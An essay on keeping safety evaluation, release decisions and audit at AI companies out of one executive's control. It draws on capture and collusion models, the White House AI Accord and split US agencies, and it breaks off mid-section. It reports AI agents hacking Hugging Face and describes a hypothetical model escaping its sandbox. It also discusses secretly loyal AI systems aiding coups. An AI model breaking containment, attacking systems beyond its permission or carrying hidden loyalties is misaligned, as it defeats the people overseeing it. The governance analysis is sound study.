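# Separating safety evaluation, release and audit inside AI companies, and keeping one executive from controlling all three

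## The three functions and how one executive can come to control them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have three jobs to do for every new model: test it for danger (safety evaluation), decide whether people may use it (the release decision), and check that the testing and the deciding went as the company claims (audit). These jobs can conflict. An evaluator may find a reason to delay a product that the decision-maker has promised to investors, and an auditor may find that either of them cut corners. Banks and listed companies face the same tension and usually give the jobs to different people. How much that achieves depends on who those people report to, and in an ordinary company nearly all of them ultimately report to the chief executive.

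### One model, from training to public use

Safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and judging whether its safeguards are enough. It starts long before public release, and evaluators have something to report at every stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems. During internal deployment, they test its alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend) and watch its behaviour closely. During external deployment, they guard against misuse and misalignment at scale.

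In a recent case, OpenAI first warned that its GPT-6 Astra model might reach a critical level of cybersecurity capability, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the "Critical" threshold of its Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. This meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. The framework therefore required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place.

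The evaluators write a report for whoever decides on release. It covers which tests they ran, what the model did, how well the safeguards held and how sure they are of these findings. At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee that reviews it and advises the leadership, so the leadership receives a recommendation as well as test results.

The release decision is whether to let people use a model, inside the company or outside it. Most models therefore need at least two decisions, one for internal use and one for external use, and the internal one is easy to overlook. The decision-maker records the choice (release, release on conditions, or hold) and the reasons for it. Engineers need that record to know which safeguards to switch on, and auditors need it later. For the public, companies commonly publish a system card, a report on what a model can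 do and how the company tested it. The system card is the company's own description of its work and cannot replace the internal documents.

In an audit, people who did not do the work check that controls exist and operate as claimed. The auditor checks whether the evaluators ran the tests that company policy promises, whether the decision-maker had the full results, and whether the safeguard that the release depended on is working today. The auditor need not repeat the tests themselves, such as the test of whether Astra can break into a well-defended network. An internal audit unit writes its report for the board of directors rather than for management. An outside evaluator, which assesses the company's models or controls but is not owned by the company, writes its report for whomever its contract names.

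### Reporting lines

A reporting line connects an employee to whoever directs their work, sets their pay and can dismiss them. People also say that someone "reports to" a committee when they only send it papers. The head of evaluation might brief a board committee every month while the head of research still directs their work and sets their salary and bonus. Organisation charts often show the stronger tie as a solid line and the weaker one as a dotted line. If the two superiors want different things, the employee has good reason to follow the one who can dismiss them.

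In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, after Johannes Heidecke, a senior figure in its safety work, resigned, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that combining research and safety would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. That is an advantage, because evaluators who work far from the researchers tend to learn of problems late. But it also puts one vice president in charge of both research and safety, who must weigh research progress against safety objections.

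### The Three Lines Model

The best-known scheme for arranging these posts comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, which published it in 2013 and revised it in 2020. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could apply it. The scheme has four actors: a governing body (usually the board), management, internal audit, and external assurance providers such as outside auditors. Three "lines" run through the organisation:

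- operating teams, who provide the product and manage the risks that come with it;
- risk specialists, who support the operating teams but also monitor and challenge them;
- internal audit, which gives the governing body independent assurance about both.

The governing body delegates responsibility to management and oversees internal audit. Management and internal audit both answer to the governing body and coordinate with each other.

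Safety evaluation can belong to either of the first two groups. Schuett gives researchers and product teams the task of identifying and estimating risks, so a team that tests its own model belongs with the operating teams. Evaluators who challenge another team's conclusions belong with the risk specialists. Management decides whether to release a model unless the board reserves that decision, and Schuett holds the executives in charge of product development or research ultimately responsible for AI risk. Internal audit and external assurance providers handle the audit function.

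In the Three Lines Model, operating teams and risk specialists are both part of management, so both normally report up to the chief executive. Only audit has a separate route to the board. A company can therefore follow the model and still leave evaluation and release under one person.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the large technology companies or the AI research laboratories had adopted it, and no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The existing research covers only internal audit. For example, in a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small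 and the survey measured only perceptions.

In a 2015 paper that Schuett summarises, Arndorfer and Minto argued that risk specialists often work too closely with the people pursuing profit and adopt their appetite for risk, and that many lack the expertise to challenge them. Other critics object that layers of oversight create a false sense of security, because each layer can assume that another is handling the problem. Schuett accepts these as real shortcomings but thinks that results depend mostly on how a company implements the scheme. If he is right, judging a company's scheme requires details of appointment, pay and access that an organisation chart leaves out.

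### Capture and the five means of control

Capture is the state in which an overseer serves the person or interest that it ought to check. It does not require a bribe, or even a conversation. An evaluator who expects the chief executive to decide on next year's budget may soften a finding without anyone asking. Five powers let one person bend an overseer in this way:

- Appointment and removal: in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
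- Pay and budget: a company can hire and pay the outside evaluator that judges it.
- Information: risk specialists may see only what the operating teams choose to show them, and may not realise it.
- Scope of work: the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026, although OpenAI says that the team remains, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
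- Changing the rules: in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

None of these examples of the powers proves capture. OpenAI described its rewritten framework as tighter, and it paused some training at the same time. The reasons for the dismissals are disputed. One of the three researchers, Mikita Balesni, believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI answered that they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", as Financial Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. An outsider cannot settle the question from those statements.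 The remaining evaluators must also guess at the reason, even when a dismissal is entirely justified, and they may err on the side of caution.

An executive can use appointments to control a safety function, and these draw less attention than dismissals. According to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a 2025 article in Obsolete, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of Preparedness to work on AI reasoning without a public announcement. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the post for a team working on healthcare. He wrote cheerfully about the change, so it would be rash to assume he was pressured. By then OpenAI had placed safety governance under the SAG, whose leadership rotates on one-year terms. A spokesperson said the terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But a leader on a one-year term will soon need another post, and the executive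 who assigns it can influence that leader's decisions.

### Who can remove whom

Separate teams are still under central control if their heads all answer to the same person. Suppose a company has a head of evaluation, a release committee and a chief auditor, each with a separate staff and budget. If the chief executive appoints all three and can dismiss them, the work is divided but the chief executive still has authority over all of it. This arrangement may still catch honest mistakes if the chief executive wants to hear about them, but it offers much less protection when the chief executive is pressing for the wrong answer.

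In the other kind of arrangement, the parts get their authority from different sources. For example, a board committee might hire the chief auditor and have the sole power to dismiss them, while the chief executive continues to direct the evaluators. Some AI companies have elements of this arrangement. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board, can hold back a release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management, appoints some of the directors.

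The two kinds can be told apart by tracing who can remove the holder of each post, then who can remove that person, until the chains meet or end. Chains that meet at the chief executive indicate central direction, even if the organization chart shows many separate units. The directors' own appointments also need checking, because if the chief executive effectively chooses them, a chain that reaches the board leads back to the chief executive. Dismissal is only one of the five means of control, so tracing it alone is rarely enough. For example, a board may have the power to dismiss a chief auditor whose budget and access to information still depend on the chief executive.

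### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a short document on "super intelligence", the term Trump has adopted for AI. The document asks AI companies for many of these arrangements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

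The Accord has four layers, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
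2. An internal checking team. The company will "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that someone remedies any issues.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. An independent external body assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. A board committee. An independent committee of the board oversees, and receives reports from, the teams operating the controls and the internal and external auditors and evaluators. It also ensures that the company remedies what they find.

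All of this is voluntary. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement, penalty or supervising agency (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). The signatories said only that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

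The largest gap here is in the second layer, which leaves open who appoints the head of the internal team, who pays the team and who can remove its members. A chief executive could do all of these things and the company would still comply. The fourth layer might close the gap, depending on what a company takes "oversee" to mean. If the committee hires and dismisses the head of the team, the team has a source of authority outside management, but if the committee only reads the team's reports, the board is well informed while management still directs the team.

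Even the team's job is uncertain. National Law Review reads the job as checking whether the controls work and whether the company is fixing problems, which is close to audit. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), summarises the same clause as including a duty "to fix any issues", which would have the team auditing its own repairs.

The Accord sets no qualifications, independence standards or testing methods for outside auditors, and does not require their findings to be published. According to National Law Review, an auditor the company chooses can still do meaningful work, but its credibility will depend on safeguards that the signatories have not yet written. None of the four layers covers the release decision or includes a veto that the person requesting a release cannot override.

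After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. A company that uses all the time available could therefore have an internal team and an auditor, both chosen by management, in place a month before the committee first meets.

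## Whether dividing the work helps when one person directs every part

A chief executive who signed the Accord could appoint an internal checking team, hire an outside auditor and add a committee that approves releases. A small calculation shows how much those three checks would protect against a release the chief executive is determined to make.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose three bodies review every model, any one of them can stop a release, and each misses 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one body doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, 0.8% of dangerous models get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

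Now suppose that one executive appoints, pays and can dismiss the members of all three bodies. When a dangerous model comes up, there is a 30% chance that this executive bends all of them into approving it. In the other 70% of cases they work honestly and miss the danger 0.8% of the time. The chance that the company releases the dangerous model is:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.3056, or about 30.6%.

If one of the three bodies is beyond the executive's reach, it keeps working when the other two give way, and it still misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. The chance becomes:

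0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.0656, or about 6.6%.

Vetoes also have a cost. If each body wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, three bodies together block 1 − 0.95³ of them, which is about 14%. The same sums for other numbers of bodies give these results:

| Bodies with a veto | Dangerous models released if the executive can bend every body | Dangerous models released if one body is beyond reach | Safe models blocked if nobody interferes |
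|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 32.8% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 6.0% | 22.6% |

When one executive directs every body, increasing the number of bodies from three to five lowers the chance of a dangerous release by about half a percentage point and blocks many more safe models. Making one of the three existing bodies independent removes most of the danger without adding a veto. A single independent body does better than five that the executive can influence.

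The 30% is a guess in an invented example, but the conclusion also holds at somewhat lower figures. Three bodies under one executive do worse than a single independent body if the executive has more than about a 19% chance of swaying all three.

Assuming that reviewers make independent errors overstates the protection all these arrangements provide. Three bodies that read the same flawed test report may all miss the same danger, in which case they protect little better than one. An executive who controls what the reviewers see can cause this without pressuring any of them.

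### When another veto is worth its cost

Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, a draft paper on how poorer countries should organise their regulators, sets out a rule for two decision-makers that draws on work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz. Applied to AI models, it needs five quantities:

- *g*, the share of models that are safe;
- *W*, the value of releasing a safe model;
- *V*, the harm from releasing a dangerous one;
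- *a*, the chance that a reviewer approves a dangerous model;
- *b*, the chance that a reviewer rejects a safe one.

Requiring both reviewers to approve is better than accepting approval from either of them when:

(1 − *g*) × *a*(1 − *a*) × *V* > *g* × *b*(1 − *b*) × *W*

The left side is the harm that the stricter rule prevents, and the right side is the value it loses. The same inequality applies when a company with a single reviewer considers adding a second veto. With the error rates used above and one dangerous model in fifty, the second veto is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 14.5 times as much harm as a safe release does good. A company might readily judge that the harm exceeds that threshold for a model that can break into well-protected networks, but not for a small update to a chatbot.

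If approval from either reviewer is enough, a dangerous model passes 36% of the time, compared with 20% for one reviewer alone. Even if the rule requires both to approve, an executive who directs both reviewers can weaken it in practice. When one refuses, the executive can take the model to the other and treat that approval as sufficient.

### What the models of collusion assume and prove

The 30% in the example was made up. Economists have tried to work out what makes an overseer easier or harder to corrupt, using models with three parties. A principal owns or regulates a business. An agent runs it and knows something the principal does not, such as its true costs. The principal hires a supervisor to find out. Collusion is a side deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to hide the truth. In a company, the agent could offer a promotion or a renewed contract instead of money.

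*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) credits Jean Tirole with the first model of such bribes, published in 1986. Tirole's model allows only one supervisor. If exposure would cost the agent 100, the agent will pay the supervisor up to 100 to stay silent, so the principal must offer the supervisor 100 to tell the truth. The principal then learns the truth but gains nothing from it, because the supervisor collects the whole amount.

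An outside auditor can change this. An earlier model, in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), treats shareholders as the principal and a company's manager as the agent. Internal auditors cost the shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and do not collude. It may then be best for the shareholders to send in external auditors at random. In this model, harsher punishment for the manager also makes collusion more expensive to prevent, because a manager with more to lose can offer a larger bribe.

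That model assumes the external auditor is honest, as acknowledged in the 1996 paper, so it shows the value of an honest outsider but not whether an outsider will be honest. An outside evaluator that hopes an AI company will hire it again next year may not fit that assumption.

In the 1996 model, no honest supervisor is available, so the principal sends two corruptible ones at the same time and sets them against each other. Suppose again that exposure would cost the agent 100, so he can afford to bribe each supervisor with at most 50. The principal promises 60 to a supervisor who exposes a colleague's lie and imposes a penalty worth 60 on the liar. If the colleague tells the truth, a supervisor gets nothing extra for telling it too, but loses 10 by lying (the bribe of 50 less the penalty). If the colleague lies, the supervisor gets 60 for exposing the lie and only 50 for joining in. Telling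 the truth pays better in both cases, so both supervisors do it and the principal never has to pay the reward.

Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée also asked whether the principal could send a second one only some of the time. They capped the reward at the amount the agent stands to lose. If supervisors either always know or never know whether they are the first or the second, no penalty is large enough to rule out collusion, because people who expect everyone else to collude don't expect to pay the penalty.

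The principal can avoid this problem by sometimes telling the second supervisor that he is second. A supervisor who knows he is second also knows that the first one lied, and he will want a bribe at least as large as the reward for exposing the lie, which the agent cannot afford after already paying the first supervisor. For example, suppose the agent stands to lose 100, the principal sends a second supervisor half the time, and tells half of those second supervisors their position. By the paper's formulas, a reward of 90 and a penalty above 210 then prevent collusion. An AI company could try something similar by having a second team repeat a random share of its evaluations, and sometimes telling that team that another has already cleared the model.

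This works only if the supervisors find hard evidence, so that the principal can tell who lied, and cannot talk to each other. Collusion also becomes more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly. Evaluators at one AI company work together for years, and many of their disagreements are matters of judgement, such as whether a model that behaved well in tests would behave well elsewhere, so a principal may find it hard to prove that any of them lied.

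### Splitting the information

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) considers several self-interested regulators with different tasks and different means of monitoring, rather than two supervisors who see the same thing. It shows that this division can protect against capture, because each regulator has less discretion to abuse. Laffont explains that when one regulator reports honestly, it becomes harder, or impossible, for the other to collude with the firm, since there may be nothing left to hide. A single regulator who held all the information could suppress it.

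The proof holds only for side deals that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. Laffont points to a larger weakness, which he finds in most work of this type. The argument depends on the separated regulators not colluding with one another. If they collude perfectly, the principal is back to having a single regulator. Restricting the flow of information between them makes collusion harder but also reduces the benefit of separating them. Laffont also warns against having overseers supervise each other, because each can then easily repay the other's leniency.

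An obvious way for regulators to collude is through a shared superior. Suppose one team tests a model for cyber capabilities, another tests its safeguards, and neither sees the other's raw results. A firm that had to corrupt both teams would struggle to coordinate them, but a chief executive who directs both can read both sets of results and give both teams the same instruction.

A company can also divide monitoring by time. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models a firm whose carelessness can cause an accident. One kind of monitor inspects the firm before any accident, and another kind investigates after one. Both check whether the firm took enough care, and the firm can try to bribe either.

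If one body both inspects and investigates, the firm can spread its bribes over more occasions, which helps it under the model's assumption that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. For example, if the cost of hiding a bribe were the square of its size, hiding one bribe of 10 would cost 100, while hiding two bribes of 5 would cost 50 in total. With separate monitors, the firm and the early monitor face the risk that a later investigator may uncover both the carelessness and the bribe. Separation therefore makes capture harder to arrange and cheaper to prevent, which makes both inspections and investigations more worthwhile.

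For an AI company, this is a reason to keep the people who investigate an incident separate from those who cleared the model for release. Investigators who had approved the safeguards would have to report their own mistake. But the result again depends on the later investigator being free to report the mistake, and an executive who commissions both the evaluation and the investigation can limit what the investigation covers.

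### When the principal is the person under scrutiny

In all these models, the principal sets the rewards and penalties and wants the truth. Whether the models apply to an AI company depends on who fills that role. If the board is the principal and the chief executive is the agent, the models give good reasons for dividing oversight, provided the board actually sets the overseers' pay and penalties. If the chief executive fills both roles, the incentives can reverse. For example, if the executive pays each of the two supervisors from the earlier example 50 for approving an AI model and imposes a penalty of 60 for objecting, each does better by approving, whatever the other does, so keeping them separate no longer helps.

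Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, notes that the standard model covers only collusion between supervisor and agent, and adds collusion between principal and supervisor. He finds that a firm exposed to both kinds does best by deterring both. His result supports denying the principal sole control of the supervisor's rewards, but a principal who benefits from collusion has little reason to agree to this limit.

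OpenAI's arrangements in October 2024, described in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), illustrate the problem. The Preparedness team tested models and reported to the SAG, which decided what to send on to the leadership and the board. The leadership chose a response, and the board could veto it. A dangerous model formally had to get past all four groups, but the leadership, which Caputo takes to mean the chief executive, appointed the SAG's members and chair after consulting the board. The company's framework did not protect the SAG or the Preparedness team from removal.

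The board also depended on these two groups for its information. If the Preparedness team found a risk and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend no action. The board's veto was formally independent of the chief executive, but directors could use it only if they learned of a problem, and for that they relied on people the chief executive had chosen. In the calculation above, a body therefore counts as outside the executive's control only if the executive doesn't control its evidence either.

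### What division still buys under one executive

The calculation held the chance of bending every body at 30%, however many there were. That is too pessimistic about division, because an executive who must win over three groups is more likely to meet someone who refuses. Laffont cites work by Rose-Ackerman and by Congleton, who argued that it may be best to increase the number of people an applicant must bribe to get a permit. If dividing the work lowered the chance of bending everyone from 30% to 10%, three centrally directed bodies would release a dangerous model in about 10.7% of cases. That is a large improvement, but still worse than the 6.6% when one of the three bodies is independent.

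Division also helps an executive who does want the truth. Laffont summarises a 1999 model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which an organisation can reward people only for the decision that follows from their work. Someone who has found good reasons to release a model, and will earn a bonus if the company releases it, has no incentive to look for reasons against, because finding them could only lose the bonus. The organisation can solve this by giving the two searches to different people and rewarding each for making a case. Governments do this when a finance ministry looks for reasons not to spend and other ministries look for reasons to spend. A chief executive can set up the same contest with both teams under his own authority, and will probably make better decisions as a result. Specialists can also learn their own part of the work in more depth, although somebody then has to coordinate them.

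Separate teams leave more evidence. When one group tests a model and another approves it, the testers normally have to write down their findings, and a decision to proceed despite those findings creates a record of the disagreement. A single team can settle the matter in conversation. The record does not stop a release, but a director, court or investigator could read it later, and an executive who expects this may be more careful. The effect depends largely on whether anyone outside the executive's authority has a right to read the record.

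When one executive directs all three departments, dividing the work does more to delay the capture of oversight than to prevent it. To get compliant overseers in every department, the executive may need to replace three heads, and each departure gives the board a reason to ask questions. The division therefore offers some protection, but little unless the board is watching.

### The argument from government

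Lawyers have debated the same problem in the US government. Neal Katyal, a law professor, argued in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) that the executive branch could check itself when Congress fails to check it. He wanted departments to have overlapping responsibilities, so that a president would hear competing advice, including objections that a single department would keep to itself. He also proposed protecting career civil servants from political dismissal, requiring reports to Congress, and having an impartial official settle disputes between agencies.

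One objection is that a president who can dismiss the heads of both departments can end their rivalry, so overlap produces competing advice only as long as the president tolerates it. Katyal's plan partly meets this objection, because its civil-service protections and reports to Congress rest on statutes that a president cannot repeal alone. The overlapping departments are the part of the plan most vulnerable to the objection, and also the easiest for a company to copy. A chief executive can create two competing safety teams and merge them again within a day.

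Caputo suggests that AI companies give internal safety teams some of the independence of agencies such as the Federal Reserve, with the board as the source of their authority. He accepts that this would slow decisions and divert resources from useful products, and he notes that American courts have increasingly accepted similar objections to independent government agencies. But he argues that the case for protected overseers is stronger inside an AI company, because its profit motive can conflict with the public good, while a government's executive at least exists to serve the public. He also concedes that internal institutions may not be enough and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

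### Staff who can refuse

Dividing the work under one executive helps largely because of the people involved. Witnesses remember what happened, evaluators put objections in writing, and some employees refuse an instruction or resign over it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader could replace them with capable AI systems that follow instructions. Developers might make these systems openly loyal to one person, or somebody might build in a secret loyalty that ordinary testing would not reveal.

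The argument is about the seizure of a state, but it also applies to oversight inside a company. Suppose that AI agents run the safety tests, draft the report and check that the company followed its own policy. An executive who can change the agents' instructions can change all three tasks at once, without having to persuade anyone. If the agents are copies of the same model, they are also likely to make the same errors, so three reviews may be worth little more than one. In the calculation, this raises the chance of subverting every oversight body and lowers the benefit of having several.

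AI reviewers could also strengthen oversight. They can read far more records than human staff can, and a company could design them to refuse improper instructions and to keep logs that no executive can delete. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against AI systems helping with a coup, and audits that look for secret loyalties. Whether such measures work inside a company depends on who can alter the systems and the logs. If only the chief executive can, automation makes that executive's control more complete. Some of the lost resistance would return if a second person, outside the executive's reporting line, had to approve any change to the reviewers' instructions.

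### Two American agencies that split

The US government has twice broken up an agency because it both promoted an industry and regulated its safety. In one case the safety body became a separate commission, and in the other it stayed under the same cabinet secretary.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear technology, promoted its commercial use and regulated reactor safety. In 1961 it separated its regulatory staff from the staff who developed and promoted the technology, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners, and critics continued to object to the conflict of interest. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated civilian nuclear safety, and another agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. The NRC has five commissioners,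 whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for staggered five-year terms.

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing and giving too little attention to wider safety problems.

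Later changes in nuclear safety are hard to credit to the split. The Three Mile Island accident led to new rules and training, and orders for new reactors had already fallen because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity. The 1974 law did clearly stop the officials who developed nuclear power from directing its regulator. The president kept authority over both sides, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Christopher Hanson, before the end of his term.

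The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The following month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS to be divided. By October 2011 three bodies had taken over its work: one for leasing, one for safety and environmental enforcement, and one for revenue.

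All three remained under the Secretary, and the leasing and safety bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary. The managers who sold leases no longer ran the inspections, which removed a direct conflict, but the conflict remained two levels higher up. In 2011 the national commission that investigated the disaster went further, recommending an independent safety agency within the department under a director with a fixed term. Salazar had also made the change by order rather than by statute, so a later secretary could reverse much of it by another order.

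In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that the safety bureau had made limited progress in improving its investigations and still relied on policies from before the disaster. The effect of the split is also hard to isolate here, because the government tightened its drilling rules in the same period, the industry changed its own practices, and disasters on this scale are so rare that a few years without one don't prove much.

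| | Atomic Energy Commission | Minerals Management Service |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the split | Congress, by statute | The Secretary of the Interior, by order |
| Where the safety body went | A separate commission | A bureau in the same department |
| Lowest official above both promotion and safety | The president | An assistant secretary |
| What an official inquiry found afterwards | Some of the promotional outlook survived (1979) | Limited progress in investigations (2016) |

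Neither history is a clean test of whether the safety body's independence was decisive, because the industries, periods and accidents all differ. Both show that staff who move into a new organisation keep their old habits and methods for years.

Hiriart and colleagues also cite Canada, where the Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, licensed carriers and crews, ran parts of the system such as airports and air traffic control, and investigated accidents. Because of growing concern about the department's independence, the government created a separate body, the Canadian Aviation Safety Board, to investigate accidents.

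The US Department of Energy had one office that wrote safety policy and supported its sites, and another that conducted safety oversight. It then combined their enforcement work in a new Office of Health, Safety and Security. Hiriart and colleagues doubted that the merger was wise, but they based this on their model rather than on a comparison of accident records. The two original offices also already belonged to the same department. An AI company whose evaluators and incident investigators all answer to one vice president is in much the same position, and could merge the two groups just as easily.

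## Choosing to whom the safety evaluators report

An AI company can have its safety evaluators report to the head of research or product, the chief executive, a committee of the board, or both management and the board. Whoever directs the evaluators decides which tests they run first, how much computing time they get and who leads them. The reporting line also affects how early the evaluators learn of a problem and how quickly they can get anyone to act on it.

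Suppose an evaluator finds on a Thursday that a new model broke out of its sandbox in 2 of 50 test runs, and the company plans to release it the following Tuesday. If she reports to the head of research, he can have the engineers who trained the model read the logs that afternoon, but he may also have promised the Tuesday date. If she reports to the chief executive, one conversation could delay the release, but she may not be able to get a meeting. If she reports to a board committee, its members are not responsible for the launch, but they have other jobs and may need days to understand the result. If she reports to both the head of research and the committee, the engineers can start on the logs and the committee hears about the finding whatever the head of research thinks of it. But she then has two superiors, who may give her different instructions.

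| Evaluators report to | Information | Speed | Standing | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research or product | Best, because they see models during training | Fast | As high as that executive's rank | Weakest, because their superior also answers for the schedule |
| Chief executive | Good if the chief executive insists on access | Fast when the chief executive is paying attention | High inside the company | Weak when the chief executive wants the release |
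| Board committee | Poor unless the board guarantees access | Slow for daily matters | High on paper, but researchers may treat them as outsiders | Strongest, if the committee is itself independent |
| Management and board | Good | Fast for routine work, slower for disputes | High | Depends on which superior controls pay and removal |

So few companies build the most capable models that they cannot be compared statistically. Most of the evidence therefore comes from banks, aircraft certification, spaceflight and OpenAI's repeated reorganisations.

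### The head of research or product

OpenAI has used this arrangement since it placed safety under Mia Glaese in July 2026. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, reports to Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary in the newsletter AI Datum Point. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Chen told staff OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

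There is a serious argument for having safety evaluators and researchers report to the same executive. Evaluators who work beside the researchers can test early versions of a model and prepare new tests when the training method changes. If the model launches two weeks after it is finished, evaluators who see only the finished version have two weeks to test it, and the developers have almost no time to fix the problems the evaluators find. A shared superior can also settle a dispute over resources by giving the evaluators computing time or lending them a researcher for a week, which evaluators in another department would have to request.

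But shorter cycles also strengthen the case against the arrangement. The more often a company releases models, the more often a safety objection could delay a release, and under this arrangement one executive is responsible for both the safety evaluations and the release date. Critics cited in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than a separate one. A head of product would probably be a worse choice than a head of research, because launch dates and revenue are a larger part of a product head's job.

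Glaese has been willing to hold up research. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, she said training runs would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new safety requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Free Press Journal reported that many projects connected with Astra or cybersecurity also remained on hold. But the company's leadership supported these pauses, which followed a public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of how an evaluator would fare in a disagreement with Glaese or Chen.

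Most of what Chen wants doesn't require this reporting line. Evaluators can sit with the researchers, attend design meetings and test every training run while somebody outside research sets their pay and decides whether they keep their jobs. The hardest advantage to reproduce is the shared superior's power over resources. A company could reserve a share of its computing time for evaluators, but it would have to keep the promise when other teams wanted the same machines.

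### The chief executive

Evaluators who report to the chief executive can deliver bad news without going through the head of research, and the head of evaluation has the same rank as the people whose work the evaluators test. If those people withhold a model or a log, the chief executive can order them to hand it over. This works well when the chief executive wants to hear about problems and has time to listen, but a busy one may see the head of evaluation for only half an hour a month.

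The arrangement offers little protection once the chief executive has decided to take a risk. Madelyn Antoncic was the respected chief risk officer of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in 2008 deepened the financial crisis. She objected as the bank took on more risk. In 2007 its management moved her to a job in government relations and gave her post to Christopher O'Meara, a former finance chief. Lehman kept its risk department but continued to raise its risk limits.

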